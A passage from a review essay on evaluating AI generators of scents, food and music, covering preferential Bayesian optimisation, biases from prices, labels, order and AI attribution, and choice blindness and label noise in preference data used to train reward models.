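| 1 | 160 | 19 | 12% |
| 2 | 141 | 14 | 10% |
| 3 | 127 | 12 | 9% |
| 4 | 115 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 105 | 5 | 5% |

A random guess would be right 5% of the time. The rate may have fallen partly because the easy smells dropped out first, but it should have risen if the descriptions had been getting much more useful. Participants' ratings also give little sign that later descriptions were more useful. In the cases where the system never found the target, similarity on a scale from 0 to 10 rose from 3.68 for the starting smell to 4.70 for the first guess, and did not improve significantly after that.

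Zhong and colleagues report an average similarity of 5.33 across all guesses, slightly above the neutral point of 5. This average includes an automatic 10 for each of the 60 correct guesses. Without those, the average is about 4.85, just below neutral.

The system was partly responsible for the poor results. Its catalogue entries described where each oil came from, such as the plant's Latin name, and the rosemary entry didn't describe the smell at all. The system was also strongly biased towards peppermint, which made up 137 of its 648 guesses. A current language model with better descriptions would probably do much better.

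The participants also found the task hard. The paper's text reports that 19 of them said they struggled to put smells into words, but its table of interview results gives 28. Some descriptions relied on personal associations. The system missed sandalwood when one participant compared it to an expensive candle, but got lavender right when another linked it to a teddy bear that helps people sleep. *ScentEcho* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that even familiar scent words can mean different things to different people. If "spicy" means cinnamon to one user and black pepper to another, a system could follow both requests correctly and satisfy only one user.

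### Learning from choices instead of words

Chen and colleagues suggest that future systems could let users choose between mixtures, so that they don't have to explain what is wrong. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020) points out that users can make such choices without a feel for a rating scale.

One way to learn from choices is preferential Bayesian optimisation, which González, Dai and colleagues developed in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) to find the best option through a series of pairwise "duels". The program estimates how much the user would like each possible recipe and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes that the user will like similar recipes about equally, so each choice also helps it estimate the appeal of recipes the user hasn't tried. After every duel, it updates the estimates and decides what to offer next. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive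 Visual Design Optimization* (2020) describes a version in which the user compares the best option so far with a new one.

Food makes this harder, because the best option so far may have gone cold. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, therefore compare each new sample with the one just before it. This also saves money, since each comparison requires only one new sample. The user can answer that the new one is better, that the old one is better, or that they can't tell. If d is how much more the user likes the new sample, the model predicts

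P(new preferred) = Φ((d − γ) / s)

P(old preferred) = Φ((−d − γ) / s),

and the remaining probability goes to "can't tell". Here s is the amount of noise in the comparison, and γ is the smallest difference the user notices. With s = 1, γ = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the user prefers the new sample 42% of the time and the old one 21% of the time, and can't tell 37% of the time.

The program then picks the recipe that, when compared with the previous one, should reveal the most about how good the best possible recipe is. It avoids recipes so similar to the previous one that the user would learn nothing from comparing them, and recipes so different that the answer is obvious. On mathematical test problems with simulated answers, this method beat earlier ones once 10–20% of the answers were "can't tell".

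Erarslan and colleagues ran a test with real food using an extruder, a machine that cooks and shapes food by forcing it through an opening. The samples had to be judged while still warm. The researchers present the test as a demonstration that the method is practical, which is a weaker claim than saying it finds better food.

Their model also leaves out any effect of order or lingering taste, which matters because the new sample always comes second. If people tend to favour whatever they tasted last, the program will count that tendency as progress. In a loop based on choices, researchers could check for this by making the same recipe twice in a row as a sham revision. A user without an order bias should choose the second sample no more often than the first.

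*Physically Consistent Preferential Bayesian Optimization for Food Arrangement* (2022) shows another way to check such a loop. Four men who knew tempura well each selected a favourite arrangement of it on a plate. That arrangement stayed in view while they chose between arrangements, so the researchers could measure how close the program came to a known target. The test covered only how the food looked, but a smell study could use a real orange as the target.

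Interactive evolution is a simpler method. A program creates variants, people judge them, and the program makes new variants by combining and randomly altering the features of the popular ones. The best-known musical example is DarwinTunes, which Robert MacCallum and colleagues described in 2012. Almost 7,000 people rated short loops of sound on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", according to New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism*. The program bred new loops from the most liked ones and discarded the rest.

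The loops became more appealing at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. In a commentary summarised by BEACON Center, an evolution research centre, the biologist Chris Adami suggested that mixing parents' features was breaking up good combinations of rhythm and chords. When repeated refinement stops producing better results, the cause may therefore be the method of revision, rather than listeners having heard all they wanted.

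MacCallum and colleagues also had listeners rate musical loops from different generations without knowing which generation each came from. The listeners preferred loops from later generations, and they had not requested any of the revisions, so they had no reason to be polite about them. A smell study could use the same check, although someone would have to remix the early versions.

A crowd's votes can only steer music towards shared taste. According to *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, the harmony and rhythm of the musical loops moved towards what people commonly find pleasing in Western pop. A developer who wants to capture personal taste needs a separate refinement loop for each listener, like the one in *Interactive music composition driven by feature evolution*, where a single user rates the rhythm and tone of four melodies in each round. Such a loop is more sensitive to the user's inconsistency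 because there are no other people's ratings to average with theirs.

As with paired votes, the winner may be something nobody likes. In *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance*, 13 volunteers picked their "favourite/least disliked" of five versions of a piece in each of four rounds.

### Refining music without the user

Some developers have removed the user from the loop. *MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which one model writes a list of requirements for a piece of music and another, Music Flamingo, scores the audio of each attempt. Music Flamingo is the same judge that gave identical scores for seven qualities when it rated them together. Here it answers a separate yes-or-no question about each requirement, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes". The first model then rewrites the prompt to fix whatever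 scored badly and records which changes helped.

With nine attempts per request, the refinement loop raised the score of the generator ACE-Step from 67.6 to 76.3 out of 100, on a set of 100 requests based on ones from real users. It raised the score of another generator, YuE2-3B, from 76.5 to 82.1, slightly above the commercial system Suno v5.5 at 81.9. But Suno had only one attempt at each request, and the judge that produced these scores had also guided YuE2-3B's revisions.

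Liu and colleagues include a control that the smell studies lack. On 20 of the requests, they also had the generators make nine attempts from the original prompt, without any feedback, and kept the one that Music Flamingo scored highest.

| Generator | One attempt | Best of nine, no feedback | Full system, nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | 75.9 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| YuE2-3B | 81.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 |

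More than half of the improvement came from making nine attempts and keeping the best one. The rest came from the other parts of the system, including looking up background information and revising in response to feedback. Without this comparison, readers could easily have credited the whole improvement to feedback.

Three human experts also rated 400 clips, four for each request, without knowing which system had made them. They rated ACE-Step higher with the refinement system than without it, and rated Suno v5.5 highest of the four systems. The test didn't include YuE2-3B, so no listener has confirmed that its refined music matches Suno's.

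Each clip got one rating on each question, all from the same expert, so we can't calculate how well the experts agreed. The same expert rated all four clips for a request, so one expert's harshness wouldn't have favoured any system. But another expert might have ranked those four clips differently.

The missing overlap also makes it hard to evaluate the automatic judge. In a separate test with 1,536 expert ratings, Music Flamingo's scores for individual requirements correlated with the experts' at 0.69. As with the smell panels, the highest correlation a judge could reach depends on how well two experts would agree. That maximum is about 0.71 if their ratings would correlate at 0.5, which would make this judge nearly as good as possible, but about 0.89 if they would correlate at 0.8. Having a second expert rate even a tenth of the clips would have helped to estimate that agreement.

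The experts rated whether the music fulfilled the request and were told to ignore whether they liked it. The people who made the original requests did not judge the results. One request was for upbeat battle music for a game set on open plains, with flutes and African drums. The requirements used to judge it added "bright and cheerful major-key tonality" and an exchange between flute and drums. An expert had approved these additions as plausible, but the person who wanted the music might have preferred a minor key.

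### Is refinement necessary, and does it change the user?

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues argued that what smells "correct" depends on a person's memories and circumstances. They therefore considered refinement "a structurally necessary component" of any general-purpose system for generating aromas, not just a workaround for a model's limitations.

The argument is partly right. A model can't learn what one particular grandmother's house smelled like from data about other people, so the user has to supply that information, though not necessarily through revision. The participant who asked for that smell suggested that the system start with questions about the food, the people and the season. The system could also offer several mixtures and let the user choose. Some personal requests also succeed on the first attempt, as "Sister's hug" did.

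Most of the evidence for refinement also comes from cases where the right answer doesn't depend on the person. When participants compare a generated orange with a real one, a better model would get closer on its first attempt and need less correction. Refinement in those cases works around the model's limitations, which may still be useful. The open-ended sessions are a more relevant test of the claim, but they involved only five people and had no sham revisions.

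Another objection is that the loop may change what the user wants. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) explicitly states the usual assumption that the user has a fixed preference with a single peak, and that uncertainty only adds noise to the answers. Someone with a vague memory of a kitchen may not fit this description. After smelling five versions, they may remember the fifth version better than the kitchen, and rate it highly because it has become familiar.

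The open-ended sessions show that users' goals can change, at least from one request to the next. After a successful forest smell, one participant began thinking about the same forest in winter or after rain. The woman who had asked for "Sister's hug" went on to request the smell of a cloud, and said that combining the system with her imagination gave her "endless new ideas". For an artist, this may be the best reason to use such a system. But if the goal changes during refinement, a rising rating no longer shows that the system is getting closer to the original request.

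Researchers could test for this by starting the same user's loop from two very different first versions, on separate days. If the user can hardly tell the two final mixtures apart, the user probably had a definite smell in mind. If the mixtures are very different and the user gives both a 6, either several smells fit the request equally well or the starting point influenced what the user wanted. The user could then smell both mixtures a few weeks later, without labels, and say whether each still fits.

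## What shifts a judgement besides the output

The starting point of a refinement loop can influence which smell a user ends up wanting. People's judgements can also depend on an item's price or name, on who they think made it, and on what they tried just before. These factors are separate from the smell, food or music itself, so a developer who ignores them may wrongly attribute their effects to the model.

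### Expectations from prices and names

A wine's price adds to what people expect it to taste like. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, measured the effect with 30 people in a brain scanner. Each person took 108 small sips of three wines, all of which cost €12 a bottle in shops. Before each sip, a screen showed a price of €3, €6 or €18, and every wine appeared at every price. On a 9-point scale, the wines averaged 4.19 at €3 and 5.21 at €18, so the higher false price raised ratings by about one point.

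A week later, the same people tasted the wines without prices and gave them an average of 5.03. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the low price reduced enjoyment more than the high price increased it. However, ratings also fell during the scanner session, by about 0.6 points between the first and last of the 36 sips of each wine, according to the fitted trend. The blind tasting was much shorter, so this decline wouldn't have lowered its average. Adding back half of the drop gives about 4.5 for the €3 label and 5.5 for the €18 label, with the blind score roughly midway between them. The high price may therefore have increased enjoyment about as much as the low price reduced it.

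In one experiment, people reported more pleasure from the same wine when it was priced at $45 or $90 than at $5 or $10. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, a later paper, considers the objection that they may have said so only because it seemed the right answer. Brain scans are some evidence against this, because activity in regions that respond to reward partly accounted for the link between price and rating. But no region passed the strictest correction for searching the whole brain, and the thought of drinking an expensive wine may be pleasant in itself.

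Names can have a large effect on how pleasant people find a smell. In *Cognitive Modulation of Olfactory Processing*, de Araujo, Rolls and colleagues (2005) gave 12 people a mixture of isovaleric acid and cheddar flavouring while a screen showed either "cheddar cheese" or "body odor". The average pleasantness rating was −0.10 with the first label and −0.86 with the second. That difference of 0.76 is almost as large as the 0.81 between two different smells in the same experiment, labelled "flowers" and "burned plastic". The label did not significantly change how strong the mixture seemed.

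The labels also affected ratings of clean air, which people rated 0.02 when it was labelled cheese and −0.40 when it was labelled body odour. More than half of the effect therefore appeared without any smell, so people may partly have been rating the word or a smell they imagined. But *A rose by any other name* reports that names did not affect skin conductance or sniffing when people smelled only odourless water, so the bodily reactions in that study depended on a real smell. Oxford University Press's *Sensation & Perception, 4e* describes a similar experiment in which people judged the same mixture of acids twice, a week apart, and gave very different judgements when it was called "vomit" and "Parmesan cheese".

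The remedy is blinding, which means hiding information that could create an expectation. In *From By‐Products to Flavored Oils*, for example, 70 people tasted oils labelled with random three-digit codes, in a plain white room away from where the researchers had prepared them. People can still form their own expectations without this information. A taster may recognise a Big Mac, or decide from the first sip that a wine must be cheap.

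Hiding the name of a smell also has a drawback, because people are good at telling smells apart but bad at identifying them. Someone may recognise a spicy, sweet mixture as gingerbread only after hearing the word. In the scent dispenser study, participants learned the target's name before they smelled the three candidates. This helped them know what to look for without revealing the answer, because none of the candidates had a label.

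The similarity ratings are more vulnerable than the forced-choice scores. Participants knew that both the real smell and the generated one stood for a cinnamon roll, and a shared name may make two smells seem more alike. Researchers could test this by withholding the name from half of the participants and checking whether their forced-choice scores, similarity ratings or both went down.

### White wine with red colouring

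Colour creates expectations too. Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001), in *The Color of Odors*, had 54 students of wine science compare a white Bordeaux with a red one. Each student listed words for the two smells and said which wine each word suited better. A week later they got their lists back with two glasses of the white wine, one coloured red. They assigned most of the words they had chosen for the red wine, such as blackcurrant and cherry, to the coloured glass.

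The students in this experiment had to decide which of two nearly identical wines smelled more of blackcurrant, and colour was the only obvious difference. The result shows that colour guides people's choice of words when smell gives them little information. It doesn't show that the students would have mentioned blackcurrant without the list. It also doesn't show that wine experts can't tell red from white, as people often claim, because nobody asked the students to do that. When Morrot and colleagues did ask people to identify a wine's colour by smell alone, the participants were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

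To check that the colouring had no smell, the researchers gave 50 other people a triangle test, using dark glasses and coloured light to hide the drinks' colour. The participants got 120 of 300 trials right, compared with the 100 expected from guessing. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, although the paper describes the result as no significant difference. After correction for guessing, people noticed a difference in one trial in ten, so the colouring may have had a faint smell, though probably not enough to explain the paper's main result.

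A burger's appearance is harder to hide. A blindfold would work, but the texture and appearance of food are part of what the chef and the recipe produce, so removing them could mask a real strength or weakness.

### The belief that a machine made it

A listener who learns that a song came from an AI model may expect it to be worse, or may miss the feeling that a person is expressing something. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI-generated clips to 178 people in three randomly assigned groups. The first group was told that AI had composed the music, the second that it came from film soundtracks, and the third that some clips were human and some were AI, and that they had to guess which. Average liking on a 5-point scale was 2.88 with the AI label, 3.18 with the soundtrack label and 2.87 in the guessing group.

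After adjustment for personality, musical background and attitudes to AI, the soundtrack label raised ratings by an estimated 0.21 points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.43). The study interprets this as a sign that attitudes to AI, rather than the label, caused most of the original difference. But random assignment should have given the groups similar attitudes, and the interval still includes the original 0.30. The study is therefore weak evidence that the label doesn't matter. "Soundtrack" may also suggest professional film music, which could make people rate more generously than "composed by a human" would.

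Clips from Suno scored 0.59 points higher than clips from Stable Audio, a difference nearly three times the estimated effect of the label.

In October 2026, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues reported a larger, preregistered experiment with 400 people in *Moral echoes*. All three songs were by human musicians, with lyrics in Norwegian so that the British and American listeners wouldn't understand them. Before each song, listeners read a short description of its supposed creator. Half the listeners were told it was a human musician, and the other half that it was an AI model. The AI label made no significant difference to any of the eight emotional and aesthetic measures.

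With a neutral description, listeners rated their liking for songs labelled as AI 4.1 points out of 100 lower than for songs labelled as human (95% confidence interval from 10.1 lower to 1.9 higher). The label may therefore have no effect, or it may lower liking about as much as a story of bad conduct, which lowered it by 8.4 points for the human musicians. The experiment was better at detecting the effect of bad conduct because every listener heard a song with each kind of story. Different listeners got the human and AI descriptions, so differences between generous and harsh raters didn't cancel out in that comparison.

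Earlier experiments also produced conflicting results. In one described by He and Sun, 120 people liked identical piano recordings less when they thought an AI was playing. In another, 64 people rated AI-generated pop songs, and the AI label did not generally lower ratings and raised those for positive emotion. Genre may explain part of this. In a series of experiments by Daniel Shank and colleagues, listeners rated classical music lower when it had an AI label, but the effect was weak or absent for electronic music, which many people expect to sound artificial.

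There is less evidence about food. In *Would you trust an AI chef?* (2024), 201 people read four recipes for lasagne and Negroni cocktails, labelled as coming from either a cookbook or an AI. The label had no significant effect on how good people expected the food to taste or whether they would make it. But when people believed an AI had written the recipes, they put less trust in the instructions for the unusual versions, such as a lasagne with bacon and tomato jam. Nobody tasted anything, so the study can't show how the label affects people's judgement of food they have tried.

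People can still suspect that something is AI-generated when a blind test hides its source. In the group that had to guess, Stammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between how human a clip seemed and how much people liked it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 people who preferred an AI-generated calm track took it for human. People may like music more because they think a person made it, or they may assume that good music must be made by a person. Suno's clips seemed both better and more human than Stable Audio's, so quality could explain both judgements.

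To learn whether suspicion affected the ratings, a researcher can ask listeners at the end of the session to guess whether AI made the music. Asking after every clip keeps the question in their minds, and listeners who had to guess each time liked the music no more than those who had been told it was all AI.

### Order and contrast

People judge partly by comparison, so an average burger can seem better after a bad one than after an excellent one. Order can matter even when the samples are identical. In a 2009 experiment by Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues, people tasted two to five glasses of wine and chose their favourite, without knowing that every glass contained the same wine. They picked the first glass more often than chance would predict.

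In a paired comparison, playing clip A first for half the listeners and clip B first for the other half stops the order from favouring either clip, but it doesn't recover the preferences of listeners who chose by order. Suppose A would win 70% of careful comparisons, but in 20% of trials listeners just pick whichever clip came first. With balanced orders, A wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of trials, which understates its lead.

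With more items, each one should appear equally often in every position and follow every other item equally often. Four songs need only four orders:

| Listener | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Even this design doesn't remove contrast completely. Suppose song D is terrible and raises the score of whatever follows it by one point. Songs A, B and C each follow D once in four sessions, so their averages rise by 0.25. D never follows itself, so its average doesn't rise, and the gap between D and the others is 0.25 points too large.

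A simpler method is to present everything twice, the second time in reverse. *Unilateral Resection of the Anterior Medial Temporal Lobe Impairs Odor Identification* describes a smell test that did this with weak and strong versions of four smells. Reversing the order gives every smell the same average position, so a steady decline in ratings affects them all equally. But it doesn't balance what comes just before each smell. In the first series, weak peach came right after strong valeric acid, which smells unpleasant. Weak citral, the other pleasant smell, followed a pleasant smell in both series. Contrast with an unpleasant smell could therefore have raised the ratings of weak peach but not those of weak citral.

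### Tired noses and repeated exposure

When a smell continues, the receptors in the nose respond to it less and less, which is called adaptation. Adaptation can also dull similar smells, so a lemon may smell weaker after an orange. With food, flavours linger in the mouth and people become full.

The drop of about 0.6 points in the wine experiment gives some idea of how much repeated tasting can lower ratings. It occurred even though people rinsed their mouths after each sip and never got the same wine twice in a row. Boredom and an hour and a half in a scanner may have contributed, so the drop can't all be attributed to adaptation. But it was more than half as large as the effect of changing the price from €3 to €18.

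Rest periods give the nose time to recover. The smell test with the reversed order presented each smell for about four seconds and allowed a minute between series in the same nostril, while the scent dispenser study allowed ten seconds between smells. Longer breaks lengthen the session, so raters may lose interest even as their sense of smell recovers. Randomising the order spreads any remaining fatigue evenly across the items, but it doesn't make the scores comparable with those from a shorter session in which people were fresher.

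Repeated exposure can also make people like something more, up to a point, because familiar things are easier to take in and feel safer. In a 2004 experiment by Karl Szpunar, Glenn Schellenberg and Patricia Pliner, people who listened attentively to excerpts of music liked them more after a few hearings but less after many.

Familiarity matters when a new song is compared with a well-known recording. Researchers can choose unfamiliar recordings and play every clip the same number of times. Stammer and colleagues played each clip twice and asked how familiar it was. These precautions address familiarity with a particular piece, but a generated pop song may still benefit from resembling thousands of songs listeners already know. One session also can't show which song people will still enjoy after a month, so researchers would have to ask them again.

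### Loudness, sound quality and the range of items

The ear is relatively insensitive to deep bass at low volume, so turning a track up can make it sound fuller as well as louder. Listeners may mistake the difference for better music. A researcher can measure the effect by including a few pairs in which both clips are the same recording, one of them three decibels louder, and checking whether listeners prefer the louder copy more than half the time.

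Loudness matching, as in the Artificial Analysis arena, evens out only the average level, so two clips can still differ in their peaks. A heavily compressed pop track stays at nearly the same level throughout, while a piano piece with the same average level may be much quieter than the pop track in some passages and louder in others.

Loudness matching doesn't change the sound quality either. He and Sun warn that studies comparing AI music with human music often fail to separate a piece's origin from its production and mixing. Converting every clip to the lowest quality in the set would make the compositions easier to compare. But if one generator produces clear stereo sound and another produces muffled mono, the conversion hides an advantage that users would hear.

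Ratings also depend on the best and worst items in the session. According to a model that the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in the 1960s, people partly judge an item by where it falls in the range they have encountered. If they did only this, the rating on a 5-point scale would be

rating = 1 + 4 × (quality − worst) / (best − worst).

Suppose a clip has a quality of 6 on some fixed scale, and the clips in the session range from 2 to 8. If listeners spread their ratings from 1 to 5 evenly over that range, the clip gets 1 + 4 × 4/6 = 3.7. The developer later drops the weak generators, and the range becomes 5 to 8. The same clip now gets 1 + 4 × 1/3 = 2.3, although neither the clip nor anybody's taste has changed. Real listeners don't follow the formula so strictly, but the example shows why average scores from different tests are hard to compare.

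Fixed anchor items reduce this problem. If every session includes the same excellent clip and the same poor one, the range of quality stays roughly constant. Tests of audio compression often use MUSHRA, a standard method in which listeners rate several versions of a recording, including a hidden copy of the original and a copy muffled by removing the high frequencies.

A muffled copy is a good anchor for sound quality but not for melody, so a test of a music generator would need other anchors, such as a well-produced but dull song. In Parducci's model, people also tend to use each part of the scale about equally often. If nine out of ten clips are excellent, listeners will therefore spread them out along the scale even when the anchors stay the same. An anchor that seemed excellent in 2024 may also no longer mark the top of the range.

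### When a blind test measures the wrong thing

Blinding helps people judge an output on its own, but they rarely encounter food or music without context. Spence (2020), in *Wine psychology*, reviews evidence that glasses, lighting and background music change how people experience a wine. *Influence of Live Music and Tasting Assessment on Hedonic and Emotional Responses* similarly treats a tasting as an event that depends on memory and emotion as well as on what is in the glass. If a song moves a listener more because somebody wrote it for a dying friend, the story is part of what the listener enjoys, and a blind test would leave it out.

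People can also dislike AI music for reasons unrelated to its sound. One participant told Stammer and colleagues that it "is built upon data without the consent of the artists". If the aim is to predict whether the person will choose to listen, it would be wrong to treat this objection as an error that blinding should correct.

This argument is strongest when the information is true. A person who enjoys a €12 wine more because it is labelled €18 may have a better evening, but the improvement depends on a false belief. An open test, in which raters know what they are judging, should therefore give them the same facts that customers would receive. Otherwise a company could improve its results by inventing a better story.

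Information about a product doesn't always change how people judge it. In *Comparison of volatile aroma compounds and consumer perception*, Korean consumers sorted milks into the same groups with and without seeing the packages, and only one milk's score rose significantly, from 6.87 to 7.25. *Plant-Based Chocolate Desserts* found no significant effect of information on how much people liked two desserts. The more popular dessert scored 7.13 blind and 6.95 informed, and the less popular one scored 4.79 and 4.61.

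A more revealing design adds a third condition, in which people read the information and rate how much they expect to like the food before tasting it. *The Power of Information* used this design with yogurts and plant-based alternatives. After reading facts about ingredients and nutrition, people expected to like the cashew version 2.12 points more than they had in the blind tasting, but the increase did not last once they tasted it with the information. A developer who had asked only about expectations would have greatly overestimated how much people liked it. The coconut version scored 5.1 in the blind tasting and 5.8 when people tasted it with the information.

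In experiments described by He and Sun, people's stated resistance to AI songs weakened after they listened, although some remained reluctant to recommend them. Asking people in a survey whether they would enjoy AI music may therefore be a poor substitute for having them listen to it.

Experiments should control for when tasters get information about a food. If people taste a burger blind, learn that an AI wrote the recipe and taste it again, the second score may drop because of the news or because they are less hungry. *A taste of things to come* describes a design that can separate these two causes, in which one group gets the information before tasting and another gets it afterwards. Comparing the groups' scores from the first tasting shows the effect of the information without the effect of a second serving.

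A blind test is the right choice when a developer wants to know whether a new version of a song generator makes better music than the old one, since both versions will carry the same label. A restaurant that wants to know whether customers will order a generated burger needs an open test with the actual menu description and price. To find out how much the AI label lowers ratings, researchers should serve the same burger or play the same song with different labels. If a song wins the blind test but loses the open one, rewriting the melody is unlikely to help.

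Open results may also go out of date faster than blind ones. Listeners who now object to AI music may get used to it or come to object more strongly, which would change a recording's open score even if its blind score stayed the same.

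## Whether stated preferences are stable enough to train on

Prices, names and the order of samples can change which item a person prefers. When a developer trains a reward model on those choices, these effects can carry over into everything the generator makes afterwards.

Reward models usually rest on the assumption that each choice is a noisy report of a stable preference. The Bradley-Terry formula, for example, gives each clip a fixed score and treats a surprising vote as random error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) split this into three assumptions: people have a preference about the outputs, the task captures it, and combining the votes recovers the right answer when people disagree. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a language model with a reward model.) Researchers have often questioned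 the third assumption, but have paid less attention to whether the votes express preferences at all.

Many psychologists hold that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may choose one option over another, yet assign the rejected option a higher value when they judge each separately. If the preference had existed beforehand, both methods should have produced the same ranking. Philip Converse had reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random between interviews, which suggested that many of them had no opinion at all.

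A constructed preference can still be useful for training. A listener who picks clip A 75% of the time, depending on whether the melody or the sound quality comes to mind, has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model can reasonably learn this preference. But if the choice depends on which clip came first, the model would learn an effect of the test's playing order instead of something about the music.

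### Swapped faces, jam and tea

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the option you receive is not the one you chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to swap in the other face.

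People noticed at once that the face they had chosen had been swapped for another in 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. The total rises to at most 26% if it includes swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed. Their explanations for choosing the swapped faces were as detailed and confident as those for faces they had really chosen. Some explanations mentioned features that only the new face had. Others described the original face. For example, one person praised a woman's smile, although the woman in the new photograph looked solemn.

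In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas, rated them and chose a favourite from each pair. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn one over and serve the rejected jam or tea as the chosen one. The experimenter made one swap per shopper.

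Shoppers noticed 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps immediately. Including people who reported the swap later or remarked that the second sample was stronger or sweeter, the totals rise to 33.3% and 32.2%. Even with cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, fewer than half noticed in any of these ways. Yet shoppers said the two samples were easy to tell apart, with average scores of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea.

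Half of the shoppers expected to take their choice home as a gift, which should have given them a reason to pay attention. The gift made no difference to how often shoppers detected swapped jams, but with tea, those expecting a gift detected fewer swaps than those who weren't (19.6% against 46.3%). Hall and colleagues suggest that some shoppers not expecting a gift claimed to notice a swap when they hadn't, but people may also be reluctant to complain about a present.

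### Fifty annotators and 200 swaps

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the kind of votes that developers use to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI assistant replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference feedback. After half of the choices, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. Four of these pages showed the reply that the participant had rejected.

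Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people objected to none of their four swaps, although nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also compared the written reasons with the two replies. Language models sorted the reasons, and a manual check followed.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong reply | 18 | 9% |
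| Reasons that fit the reply they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the reply on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant picked a reply explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". The participant seems to have invented this reason on the spot, but such cases account for 21% of the swaps rather than 91%. In another third of the trials, people's reasons still matched their original choice.

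### What a missed swap shows

Wu concludes that the preferences used in training depend on how researchers ask for them. That may be true, but the 91% figure is weak evidence for it because the computer recorded each choice before the swap. The labels would have been the same whether participants noticed every swap or none. Wu argues that people who notice but don't object "produce the same corrupted training signal", but this would be true only if the annotation software mixed up the votes and relied on people to catch the mistake.

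Noticing that a chosen reply has been swapped for another depends on remembering the choice, while a stable preference means making the same choice again. An annotator who would choose reply A every time, but forgets its wording as soon as the page changes, would miss every swap even though all her labels were right. Another annotator might remember every word and catch every swap, but choose differently the next day.

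The page also made swaps hard to spot because it showed only one reply, without saying whether it was A or B. Participants may have trusted the software more than their memory. They needed an approval rate of at least 95% on the recruitment site to take part, which may have discouraged them from complaining. Many of the pairs were probably hard to choose between, as participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF votes only 56.1% of the time. Someone who finds two replies about equally good has little reason to object when the wrong one appears.

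People may also notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with photographs, then told the 41 participants about the swaps and asked them which trials had been affected. Participants had reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't reported, and they rarely picked a trial without a swap. Their pupils had also widened during the unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Some had thought they'd pressed the wrong key, and most of those who never said anything had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

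With black-and-white faces, a second group of 23 people identified 20 of 68 unreported swaps. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps, but the rate was 83% for the photographs and 29% for the faces. The participants were in a room with an experimenter and had five seconds to look at each swapped picture, so the figures may not apply to people reading text at home.

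People can miss a change to their stated rating without adopting the new one. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a 10-point scale. The researchers later showed them three of their ratings, each altered by three points. People missed about 41% of these changes. But when they learned of the manipulation and tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered number in 3% of the trials.

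People's choices after a swap are better evidence that preferences are constructed. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe findings that people like the rejected option more within seconds of receiving it as their own choice. In *The right face at the wrong place* by Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), people rejected the face they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong movement, and this also changed their later preferences. Grassi and colleagues suggest, less dramatically, that such shifts occur because people who are nearly indifferent change their minds and then partly forget their first choice. In either case, telling users what they supposedly liked may influence their next vote.

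Choice blindness is also a reason for developers to be careful with written explanations. A diner who says why she preferred a burger may be describing the one in front of her rather than the one she chose, so her reasons are weaker evidence of what she likes than her choice is.

### What happens when labels are wrong

To test how much wrong labels harm reward models, Wu flipped random shares of the 160,800 preference labels in the HH-RLHF training set and trained two models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and one with 2 billion. The "reward signal", the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

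Flipping labels barely changed accuracy on the usual test, which measures how often the model picks the reply that people preferred. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

There is a simple reason why the gap shrinks faster than the accuracy. Suppose people prefer reply A with probability p, and somebody flips a random share e of the votes. The share of recorded votes for A becomes

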